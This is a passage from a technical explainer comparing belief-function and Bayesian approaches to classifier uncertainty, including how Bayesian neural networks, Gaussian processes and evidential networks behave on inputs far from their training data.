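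The rules in between are consistent but odd. If *a* is 40 cents, a ticket that pays either nothing or 41 cents is worth as much as one that pays either 39 cents or $1. A designer who wants both consistency and independence from the frame must therefore choose extreme pessimism, extreme optimism or one of these in-between rules, which few people would want.

The pignistic rule fails the same test if we choose a new frame at each stage. When we consider all three animals at once, the cat ticket is worth 33 cents. In stages, "horse" and "not a horse" get 1/2 each, and then "cat" and "dog" get 1/2 each, so the ticket is worth 25 cents. If we keep all three animals in the frame throughout, the staged calculation gives 2/3 × 1/2, or 33 cents again. However, the sure loss of $3 arose within a single frame, so keeping the frame fixed solves the problem only for vacuous beliefs.

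### Paying for a second photo

Suppose again that abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3, and that the classifier can get a sharp photo of the animal in *another* box from the same source for an additional loss of 0.05. If a fair lottery filled the boxes, the photo isn't worth getting. Whatever it shows, each animal still has a 1/3 chance of being in the first box, so the classifier still abstains.

If the source is unknown, the photo may be worth buying. Suppose a Bayesian suspects that most sources supply mainly one kind of animal, and so uses the prior Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If the photo shows a cat, the probability of a cat in the first box rises to 1.1/1.3, or 0.85. Naming a cat then has an expected loss of 0.15, compared with 0.3 for abstaining. The same holds for a dog or a horse, so the photo saves 0.15 on average, which is called the *value of information*, and is worth its price.

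Ignorance alone doesn't guarantee that the photo has any value. Under Dir(1,1,1), seeing one cat raises the probability that the next animal is a cat only to 1/2, so the classifier would still abstain. Even four photos would be worth just 0.003 in total, because they change the decision only if all four show the same animal.

The transferable belief model also needs an assumption about the source. If the classifier has a vacuous belief function over every combination of animals in the two boxes, a photo of a cat in one box leaves it completely ignorant about the other. The photo is then worthless, even though the ignorance mass is at its maximum. If the classifier instead has evidence of strength 0.8 that boxes from one source hold the same animal, the photo puts 0.8 on {cat} and 0.2 on Θ for the other box. The pignistic probability of a cat is then 0.87, the expected cost of naming it is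 0.13, and the photo is worth buying.

In *Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a contribution to an email discussion, Smets (1999) similarly compares a fair coin with a completely unknown sequence of zeros and ones. He would bet at even odds on either at first, but his bets on the two would differ once results came in. He notes that someone with a uniform prior over the unknown chance would also learn from those results.

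A photo of the animal in the *first* box would be worth up to 0.3 in either case, because it would reveal the answer. The value of a new observation depends on what we could learn from it, and a high ignorance mass alone doesn't determine that.

### When the two approaches choose differently

Choosing a belief function over a uniform prior can still change the action when the evidence is partial. For the indoor photo, the masses from Smets's generalised Bayesian theorem give "cat" a pignistic probability of 0.68, whereas Bayes' theorem with a uniform prior gives 0.62. If abstaining has a loss of 0.35, the belief-function classifier answers "cat" and the Bayesian one abstains, although both used the same three likelihoods. Their actions can also differ when the list of answers changes between decisions, or when the developer prefers a worst-case rule to expected utility. In a single decision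 about a completely unfamiliar input, with a fixed list of classes and pignistic odds, the two always choose the same action.

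## How do Bayesian neural networks behave far from their training data?

A Bayesian neural network averages the outputs of many networks whose weights all fit the training data. Ideally, these networks agree about inputs like those in the training set and disagree about all others. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) credits David MacKay with demonstrating this effect in experiments in 1992.

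The averaged output alone doesn't show whether the networks disagree. Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable networks. For the blurred photo, both give "cat" and "dog" 1/2 each. For the thermal image, one gives 0.95 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog", and the other does the reverse, so the average is again 1/2 each. *Mutual information* distinguishes the two cases. It is the entropy of the averaged output (a measure of its spread, in bits) minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. It is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the blurred photo and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the thermal image.

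*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of disagreement for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, although its advantage can depend on the test images and the set-up. Any such measure works only if the networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The main results on whether they do date from 2018 to 2021. Papers from 2025 and 2026 fix particular failures but don't show that networks generally disagree far from their training data.

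### Gaussian processes

The hope does hold for some Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions rather than weights. For any finite list of inputs, it gives the function's values a joint bell-curve distribution. A *kernel* sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance d between the inputs:

k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

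where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the connection fades. The value at one input then tells us a lot about nearby inputs and almost nothing about distant ones.

Suppose we use this prior for a "cat score", with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, and set ℓ to 1. We have one training photo, whose score we know to be exactly 3. At distance d from that photo, the average score is 3 × exp(−d²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²):

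| Distance from the training photo | Average score | Variance, as a share of the prior's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

At distance 2, the model has almost returned to its prior. Further training photos reduce the variance only near themselves. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common each kind of input is by placing a small bump on each training point and adding up the bumps. Roughly, the variance of the Gaussian process is a constant minus that density.

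The formula for the variance contains no labels, so relabelling every cat as a horse would change the average scores but not the variance. The variance depends only on where the training inputs lie and how the kernel measures closeness.

### When the data settle everything at once

Now suppose the cat score is a straight line through the origin, w times x, with a bell-curve prior on the slope w. One exact observation, a score of 3 at x = 1, fixes the slope at 3. The variance of the score is then zero at x = 2 and at x = 1,000. The Bayesian calculation is as correct as before, but under this prior the scores at distant inputs depend on the same slope as the scores at nearby ones.

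D'Angelo and Henning make the point with an even simpler thought experiment, in which a model has only two hypotheses and they disagree about every input. For example, one labels a picture a cat if it contains pointed ears and a dog otherwise, and the other does the reverse. A single labelled photo rules out one hypothesis, which leaves the model with no epistemic uncertainty about any picture, including a picture of a truck.

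This certainty would be justified if one of the two hypotheses were correct everywhere. A neural network can avoid unjustified certainty only if its prior gives substantial weight to functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Being able to represent many functions isn't enough, though people often expect it to be.

Bayesian ReLU networks can remain certain far from their training data. If we leave out the biases, the constants each layer normally adds, then multiplying an input by any positive number multiplies every score by the same number. So if we know the exact scores for one photo, we also know them for the same photo with every pixel value multiplied by a thousand. The variance stays at zero however far we scale the photo, whereas under the RBF kernel it rises back to the prior variance.

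### D'Angelo and Henning's experiments

Exact Bayesian inference is intractable for ordinary neural networks, so when one is confident about an input far from its training data, the approximation might be the cause. D'Angelo and Henning avoided this ambiguity by studying infinitely wide networks. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows wider, because each output is a sum of many small independent contributions, and such sums approach a normal distribution. Later work extended the result to deeper networks. The architecture determines the Gaussian process's kernel, and inference with that kernel can be exact.

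Their main test used 20 training points from two round clusters in a plane. They treated the labels as numbers to predict, because exact inference requires this, and mapped the remaining uncertainty over the plane:

| Model | Uncertainty before training | Uncertainty after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with RBF kernel | The same everywhere | Low near the clusters, high elsewhere |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | Varies with the input's size | Doesn't follow the data |
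| Infinitely wide network with cosine units | Nearly the same everywhere | Much like the RBF kernel |
| Infinitely wide network with RBF units | Fades far from the origin | Like the RBF kernel near the origin, fading further out |

D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons for the ReLU result. The network's prior uncertainty varies across the input space, and its kernel value doesn't reliably decrease as two inputs move apart. The comparison with density estimation therefore doesn't hold, and neither does the justification for treating uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

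A harder test used 50 training points on two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. A good detector should give high uncertainty in both empty regions, but only the RBF kernel and the networks with RBF units did.

They then sampled the weights of finite-width networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate method that explores the posterior by simulating a moving particle. At moderate widths, the uncertainty was already similar to that of the infinite-width version. In a classification version of the experiment, ReLU networks again agreed with one another in regions without training data. Approximate inference is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, at least in two dimensions.

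The results on images are less favourable to the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning trained models to tell two handwritten digits apart and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. An infinitely wide ReLU network scored an AUROC of 0.995, while the RBF kernel scored between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its length scale. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images show similar things, and some of the clothing was closer to the training digits than some of the test digits were. No length scale could separate the digits from the clothing, because a short one left the model uncertain about digits and a long one made it confident about clothing.

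So a kernel with a clear justification performed worse than one without, which limits what developers can learn from the experiments in the plane. But the ReLU network's success was also fragile. When D'Angelo and Henning looked for the points of lowest uncertainty in flat slices through the space of images, those points barely resembled digits, so a high score on clothing doesn't show that the network would flag other strange inputs. In an earlier version of the study, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe more cautiously present their findings as a reason for doubt and ask other researchers for evidence that would justify using Bayesian networks to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

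### Generalising or staying uncertain

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that helps a model generalise can make it worse at detecting OOD inputs. They compared the RBF kernel with a kernel that allows only repeating functions, using 35 noisy points from a sine wave. The repeating kernel had about half the error on new points from the same range, 0.014 against 0.029. Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside that range, because a repeating function continues the wave there.

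The usual ways to choose a prior favour the repeating kernel. For example, it had a higher marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the training data before fitting them. A developer who chooses priors by marginal likelihood may therefore unknowingly pick one that is less cautious about OOD inputs.

Whether that is a loss depends on the input. Suppose the animal classifier's prior encodes the assumption that colour is unrelated to species. The networks may then all correctly classify the thermal image as a cat, but strange colours will no longer help to flag an image of something that isn't on the list. D'Angelo and Henning claim only that the two aims can conflict, and their example supports this.

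### What a distribution over weights repairs

Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to soften overconfident outputs, but Hein and colleagues noted that it can't stop a ReLU network from becoming certain as we scale up an input. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this certainty to using a single setting of the weights. They proved that, for two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights puts an upper limit on the confidence.

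Suppose the last layer of a cat-or-dog classifier multiplies one feature by one weight to get the cat score. After training, the weight has a mean of 2. The feature is 1 for a typical cat photo and grows as we scale the photo up. Kristiadi and colleagues use a standard approximation, which divides the average score by √(1 + π/8 × variance of the score) before converting it into a probability:

| Standard deviation of the weight | Cat probability, feature = 1 | Feature = 10 | Feature = 1,000 |
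|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single network) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the feature, so their ratio levels off. When the weight's standard deviation is 1, about 98% of the possible weights are positive, so about 98% of the networks favour "cat" however large the feature is, and moving away from the data creates no new disagreement about the class in this example. Each network becomes certain far from the data, but their average probability for "cat" cannot exceed the share of networks that favour it, which the approximation slightly underestimates at 0.96. This upper limit is below 1 but can be far above 1/2.

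A wider distribution lowers the ceiling, but also lowers the confidence on ordinary cat photos, here from 0.84 to 0.68. The developer controls the width partly through the variance of the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues chose this variance to give high confidence on ordinary validation images and low confidence on images of random noise, so the model's low confidence on strange inputs came partly from tuning it on such inputs.

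They built the distribution with a *Laplace approximation*, which fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network and makes it wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. The version that needs the least computation does this only for the last layer. They tested this version on ten-class problems, which the theorem doesn't cover, using noise images with all pixel values multiplied by 2,000. For a CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. For a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fell only from 100% to 99.9%, and the AUROC was 0.096, far worse than guessing. A version that covered all the layers lowered MNIST confidence to 55.6%.

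According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a general weakness of the last-layer method is that it does not account for uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers produce the same features for a truck as for a horse, every possible last layer will give the truck the same prediction as the horse.

The Laplace approximation can also give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, while in another network both weights are 2. The two units have the same effect on the output. But if the prior gives each weight a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second pair has about 90 times the prior density of the first. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that a common form of the method,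 which chooses the prior variance from the training data, gives substantially different results for such networks. It proposes balancing the incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the bell curve, so that the result no longer depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights describes the function. Flat priors have a similar problem, since they depend on an arbitrary choice of description. The paper also reports better uncertainty estimates, but its main guarantees cover only the invariance.

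Other methods reduce confidence far from the training data without using a posterior. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probabilities on noise images, and on images near them chosen to make the network as confident as possible. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the data. For the animal classifier, this would resemble adding "something else" to the frame. The proof concerns inputs extremely far from the data, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will assign an ordinary photo of a truck to the extra class.

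### When averaging makes the answers worse

Disagreement between networks is a useful warning, but the prediction is an average over those same networks and can be inaccurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared a Bayesian average sampled by HMC with a single trained network. The Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

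They explain this with the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are always black and so have the value 0. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and since any weight times 0 is 0, the training data provide no information about the weights on these pixels. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior. If a test image has bright corners, each sampled network multiplies that brightness by an arbitrary number. Standard training also provides no information about these weights, but its penalty on large weights pushes them to zero, so a single trained network ignores the corners.

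The arbitrary numbers do not cancel out in the average, because ReLU units replace negative totals with 0. Suppose a hidden unit's total is 3 for a cat's ears, plus the brightness of a corner times a random weight with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the corner is black (brightness 0), the output is always 3. At a brightness of 5, the average output is 3.8. At 20 it is 9.6, so a unit that detected ears now responds mainly to the corner.

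Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training set. Noise tends to disturb such sums, which fits their finding that noise hurt Bayesian networks most. They propose a prior that tightly constrains the first layer's weights in directions where the training images hardly vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks much more accurate on shifted images, although they still did worse than a single network on some low-contrast images.

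This repair should also reduce disagreement in exactly the directions that mark an image as unusual. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark (2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. It starts from a trained network, finds the directions in which small changes to the weights leave the predictions on the training data unchanged, and varies the weights only in those directions. The resulting networks make nearly the same predictions on the training data but can differ elsewhere, as the original hope required. The thesis reports state-of-the-art OOD detection for large models.

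The two results are compatible because Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, while the thesis measures confidence and detection. Random weights in directions the training data doesn't determine can make a prediction wrong, but the resulting disagreement between sampled networks can still be a good warning. A similar contrast appears with small training sets. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks trained on these sets can be less accurate than a single network, whereas Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian OOD scores beat the matching non-Bayesian ones with 5,000 training images or fewer. For the thermal cat, a developer could take the answer from a single network and use the disagreement to decide whether to trust the model.

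### Choosing a prior over functions

If the prior over functions determines how a network behaves far from the data, it makes sense to choose that prior directly. Several methods search for a prior over weights that makes the network behave like a chosen Gaussian process, such as one with an RBF kernel. The network's uncertainty could then grow with distance from the data, as the Gaussian process's does.

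D'Angelo and Henning point out that all of these methods need the developer to specify a region of inputs in which to enforce the match. In their one-dimensional example, a network matched the chosen process inside the region but not outside it. For images, the developer would have to supply points that cover the relevant inputs, including thermal images and trucks. This is close to training on OOD examples, and it leaves the network's behavior uncontrolled on inputs that nobody thought of.

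*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the distribution that generates the data instead of on the network's weights. It notes that a popular approximation, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior over weights, often underestimates uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of training data. Its own method starts with a guess at the data distribution and a number α, which is how many observations the guess counts for. After n training examples, the expected distribution gives the guess a weight of α/(α + n) and the observed data the rest. For example, if α = 10 and n = 990, the guess gets 1% of the weight. The disagreement among networks trained on different plausible data distributions represents epistemic uncertainty.

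This should preserve uncertainty for inputs that the initial guess covers. But if the guess contains only ordinary animal photos, it does little to make the networks' predictions differ on a thermal image. The developer is now making an assumption about the data rather than the weights, and that assumption may be easier to inspect.

### Distance-aware layers

The RBF kernel works well when the distance between inputs reflects how similar they are, but pixel-by-pixel distance reflects the similarity of images poorly. One compromise is to compute features with a neural network and apply a Gaussian process to them. Kristiadi and colleagues tested one such model, and its average confidence on the scaled-up MNIST noise was 58.6%, compared with 99.9% for the last-layer Laplace approximation, although the Laplace version did better overall.

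The network may still give a truck and a horse the same features, though. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to prevent this. It has two parts:

- It limits how far each layer can distort distances. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input. SNGP limits the size of the weights so that, when two inputs differ, their corrections differ by less than the inputs do. The correction then can't cancel the difference.
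- It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses an RBF kernel. As the features move away from those of the training photos, the variance returns to its prior value.

Suppose each block's corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between the inputs. After one block, the inputs are then 0.5 to 1.5 times as far apart as before. After ten blocks, the distance is guaranteed only to be between about 0.001 and 58 times the original. Two different images can't have identical features, but their features can be very close. A tighter limit would preserve distances better but leave the network less able to learn useful features. It would also preserve the pixel distances that failed on handwritten digits.

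*PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a related theorem for models that estimate how common a set of features is in the training data. Under certain conditions, this estimate falls to zero as we scale up almost any input to a ReLU network. One condition is that none of the network's features duplicates a combination of the others. Like the results of Hein and of Kristiadi and their colleagues, the theorem covers inputs extremely far from the training data and doesn't establish what happens with more ordinary inputs, such as a photo of a truck.

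### Deep ensembles

The simplest remedy is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the outputs. The networks in such a *deep ensemble* usually reach different solutions, so they can disagree on inputs where training didn't constrain their outputs. Izmailov and colleagues group deep ensembles with approximate Bayesian methods, while Kristiadi and colleagues list them as non-Bayesian.

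Ensembles avoid the problem with dead pixels because each member is a single trained network that has learned to ignore them. In the MNIST experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy on images with added fog or changed brightness, while one kind of Bayesian network did no better than guessing. But members that all ignore a feature can't disagree about it, so the training penalty that protects their accuracy can also remove a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Izmailov and colleagues note that without the penalty, the weights on dead pixels would stay at their random starting values, and the members would differ there much as samples from a prior do. The starting weights and the penalty together act as the prior, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

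Ensembles can do well in practice, and *probly* (2026) reports that they clearly outperformed a single network at detecting unfamiliar images in tests based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But their members aren't trained to disagree about OOD inputs. Li and colleagues argue that neither ensembles nor Bayesian methods solve the problem they found in ordinary classifiers. If pointed ears are enough to identify cats in the training set, ten networks may all learn to rely on them, and all may classify a fox as a cat.

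### What the model falls back on

Even when a model does return to its prior, its predictions depend on that prior. If the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel supplies the score for choosing between cat and dog, the average probability of a cat is 1/2 far from all the training photos. When the prior gives the score a standard deviation of 1, only 3% of the possible functions assign a probability above 0.9 to either animal. When the standard deviation is 10, 83% do. As with the single-weight classifier earlier, a prior can favour neither animal and still make it likely that one of them gets a probability close to 1.

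A Bayesian neural network starts with the uncertainty in its prior over functions, which depends on the architecture as well as the distribution over weights. Training data reduce this uncertainty at any input where the prior relates the network's output to its outputs on the training inputs. An RBF kernel relates outputs only for nearby inputs, while other priors can do so at any distance. A developer who trains a network on photos of cats, dogs and horses and wants it to be uncertain about trucks has to choose a prior under which those photos don't settle how to classify trucks.

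## How do networks that output belief functions behave far from their training data?

A network that outputs a belief function can put nearly all its mass on Θ for a photo of a truck. Whether it does depends on how it computes the masses. In the design that Denœux published in 2000, the mass on Θ has to grow as an input moves away from a set of reference points. Later designs apply this idea to learned features, which weakens the guarantee, or drop distance altogether, which removes it.

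### Belief from nearby prototypes

Denœux's *evidential neural network* summarises the training set with a number of *prototypes*, which are points in the input space. Each prototype has a degree of membership in every class, and its memberships add up to 1. Training adjusts both the positions and the memberships. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, set out the calculation in three steps:

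1. Measure the distance d from the input to each prototype and convert it into a support, s = α exp(−η²d²). The number α, between 0 and 1, is the most support the prototype can give, and η controls how fast the support fades.
2. Turn each support into a mass function. The prototype shares s among the classes according to its memberships and puts the remaining 1 − s on Θ.
3. Combine all the mass functions by Dempster's rule.

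In a simplified example with only cats and dogs, each photo is a single number. The cat prototype sits at 0 and the dog prototype at 4, with α = 0.95 and η² = 0.5. Each prototype gives an input at 2 a support of 0.95 × exp(−2), or 0.129, and puts the remaining 0.871 on Θ. Dempster's rule multiplies the two masses on Θ to get 0.759, then divides by 0.983 to account for the small conflict between "cat" and "dog". The combined ignorance mass on Θ is therefore 0.77.

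The last column of the table shows what Bayes' theorem gives if cats and dogs are equally common and each follows a bell curve around its prototype with a standard deviation of 1.

| Input | Belief in "cat" | Belief in "dog" | Ignorance mass | Bayesian probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
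| 4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods use the same exponentials of squared distance. Bayes' theorem uses their ratio, and at 10 the dog curve is about 80 trillion times as high as the cat curve, so "dog" gets almost all the probability. The evidential network uses their absolute size. Both supports are tiny at 10, so step 2 puts almost all the mass on Θ.

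Far from the prototypes, the ignorance mass stays high after Dempster's rule combines their evidence, because the combined ignorance mass is always at least the product of the individual prototypes' ignorance masses. Even with 100 prototypes, all at least 5 units away, the combined ignorance mass is at least 0.9996.

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel becomes uncertain far from its data for much the same reason, since the influence of each training point fades with distance. This fading produces the ignorance, which a belief function can conveniently represent.

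The belief function distinguishes two cases that a single probability distribution merges. Suppose training produces a prototype for blurred photos, with a membership of 1/2 in "cat" and 1/2 in "dog". A blurred photo very close to it gets a mass of 0.475 on each animal and 0.05 on Θ, while a photo far from every prototype gets nearly all its mass on Θ. In both cases, the pignistic probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are 1/2 each.

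The guarantee doesn't specify how far an input must be from the prototypes for the ignorance mass to be high. That depends on η, which is fitted only to the training photos. If η² were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the ignorance mass would be 0.12 at 2 and 0.84 at 10, and if η were 0, the support would not decrease with distance at all. Dempster's rule also treats the prototypes as independent evidence, even when they summarise much the same photos. Ten cat prototypes that each give a support of only 0.1 bring the ignorance mass down to 0.35.

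### Predicting a number

*An Evidential Neural Network Model for Regression Based on Random Fuzzy Numbers* (Denœux, 2022) extends the design to predicting quantities such as an animal's weight. Each prototype has its own prediction and a precision that decreases with distance in the same way. The network adds up the precisions, and when their total, h, is 0, the belief function is vacuous.

The output includes a lower and an upper expected value, which lie √(π/(2h)) below and above the central prediction. With one prototype that has a precision of 4 (for weights in kilograms) and whose influence fades as in the example above, the bounds are 0.63 kg either side of the prediction at the prototype, 1.7 kg at distance 2, and about 5,000 kg at distance 6. The last range is too wide to be useful as a prediction, which is appropriate for an input that resembles nothing in the training set.

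Denœux trained the model on 200 points with a gap in the middle of the input range. The prediction intervals widened in the gap and where the data were noisier. On new points from the same distribution, the intervals meant to contain 50%, 90% and 99% of the values contained 76%, 96% and 99.7%, so they were somewhat too wide. No test points fell in the gap, so these percentages don't show whether the intervals there had a sensible width.

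### When the distance is between features

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, so Tong and colleagues put the prototypes in a space of learned features. A convolutional network computes these features by scanning the image with small filters, and the belief layer replaces the usual softmax. A final layer assigns the image to one class or a set of classes, depending on how much credit the user gives an imprecise but correct answer.

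The change hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, which rose from 93.5% to 93.6% with one of the three feature extractors. At intermediate settings of the credit, the evidential classifiers answered Θ for many images from other datasets, while the softmax versions did not. Tong and colleagues attribute this to distance, since an image whose features lie far from every prototype gets little support for any class.

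But the guarantee now applies to features rather than images. Suppose the network in the example above computes a single feature, which is near 0 for cats and near 4 for dogs. If the feature is 0.2 for a truck, the belief in "cat" is 0.93 and the ignorance mass is only 0.07. The belief layer is working as designed, but it receives only this feature, so it can't use any other information about the truck.

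Training may make this more likely. Moving a cat photo's features closer to a cat prototype raises the belief in "cat" and lowers the loss. Tong and colleagues' formulas pass the error signal back through the distances to the feature extractor, so the features and prototypes adapt to each other. Nothing in the loss keeps the features of trucks away from the cat prototype. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) describes the same joint training for belief layers that outline tumours and other regions in medical scans. *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation*, a review of that field by Huang, Ruan and Denœux (2022), lists ease of merging with deep networks as an advantage of distance-based methods.

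The extreme case is *feature collapse*, in which the features take only a few distinct values whatever the input. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls its consequences for OOD detection catastrophic. Less extreme overlap also harms detection. For example, Li and colleagues' distance-based detector could barely tell the dogs from the training classes. Their network had no belief layer, but adding one would not have separated features that already overlapped.

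Tong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their classifiers rejected more of MNIST's handwritten digits than of CIFAR-100's photographs. Digits look nothing like the ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas photographs of unfamiliar objects share many textures and shapes with them. The layer was therefore less effective at flagging the inputs that are easier to mistake for a known class.

One possible repair is to stop the feature extractor from giving different images similar features. A developer could put a belief layer on top of distance-aware features like SNGP's, but the limit on how much they distort distances would be as loose as it is in SNGP. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers* derives a condition under which its layers collapse to constant values, and finds that giving the prior functions a larger variance prevents this. That result applies only to layers built from Gaussian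 processes, not to the convolutional networks under Tong and colleagues' belief layer. Even layers that don't collapse to a constant could still give trucks and cats similar features.

### The belief function inside an ordinary classifier

Denœux showed in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* that a standard classifier can be read as combining mass functions by Dempster's rule. Each feature counts as a piece of evidence, and the softmax probabilities are the plausibilities of the single classes, rescaled to add up to 1. The underlying mass function contains more information than these probabilities.

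With two classes, a feature that adds w to the cat score puts 1 − exp(−w) on {cat} and exp(−w) on Θ, and a feature that counts towards "dog" works the same way. Combining one feature of each kind gives:

| Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Softmax probability of "cat" | Ignorance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 |

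The first two rows have the same softmax output, but the first has no evidence and the second has strong evidence on both sides. A developer can recover this distinction from a network someone else trained. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) uses this reading to look for false statements by models that answer questions about images.

The last row multiplies both weights in the third row by ten, as would happen in a simple ReLU network without biases if we multiplied every pixel value by ten. The ignorance mass falls almost to zero, so this reading does not fix the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. A strange image gets a high ignorance mass if it barely activates the features and a low one if it activates them strongly.

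### Training with Yager's rule

A network that combines several sources of evidence also has to handle conflict between them during training. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, Sulc (2026) argues that Dempster's rule handles this badly and that Yager's rule, which moves the conflict mass to Θ, works better.

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, where κ is the conflict mass. When the sources almost completely contradict each other, 1 − κ is close to zero, so small changes in κ can greatly change the result.

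Suppose one source puts 0.99 on "cat", another puts 0.99 on "dog", and both put the remaining 0.01 on Θ. Dempster's rule gives "cat" and "dog" a belief of about 0.50 each. If the first source raises its 0.99 to 0.999, the belief in "cat" rises to 0.91. Under Yager's rule, the same change alters no mass by more than 0.009, because nearly all the mass is on Θ before and after.

Sulc calculates this sensitivity for two sources that back different classes equally strongly. Under Dempster's rule, the largest gradient rises from 1.33 at a conflict mass of 0.25 to about 5,000 at 0.9998. Under Yager's rule, no gradient of the combined masses with respect to the input masses can exceed 1. A developer who uses Dempster's rule can set a minimum for 1 − κ, but Sulc objects that this minimum has no meaning in the theory and interferes in the cases of strong conflict the theory is meant to handle.

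The danger seems modest in practice. Sulc's network combines the outputs of three *heads* (small output layers that share the same features), and their average conflict on CIFAR-10 test images was only 0.022. With a minimum of 10⁻⁸ for 1 − κ, the version with Dempster's rule trained successfully and reached 94.26% accuracy, compared with 94.33% for the version with Yager's. Dempster's version was better at flagging unfamiliar images. Sulc's evidence of unstable gradients comes from the calculation and from 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average conflict of 0.75, where Dempster's gradients were about seven times as large as Yager's.

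The result of Yager's rule depends on the order in which the sources are combined, but this hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. Changing the order of the three heads shifted the masses by about 0.002 in total and changed no image's predicted class.

### Ignorance mass and human disagreement

Sulc compared the network's ignorance mass with CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ignorance mass tended to be higher for images on which people disagreed more, although the network had trained only on single correct labels, not on these people's answers. The rank correlation was 0.278, where 1 means that two orderings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

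This relationship is weak, and Yager's rule isn't the cause, since Dempster's rule gave 0.263. The rules differ more in how much ignorance mass they assign. On the most disputed tenth of the images, the average was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's. Sulc argues that only the larger masses from Yager's rule can serve directly as amounts of ignorance. But 0.044 is very small for images that people found hard to label.

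In a second test, 100 people judged how the two sentences in each of 1,514 pairs were logically related. Ignorance mass had a correlation of 0.346 with their disagreement, lower than the 0.390 for the entropy of an ordinary softmax output. Sulc claims that the ignorance mass works for both images and language and comes with a belief and a plausibility for each class, not that it predicts disagreement better.

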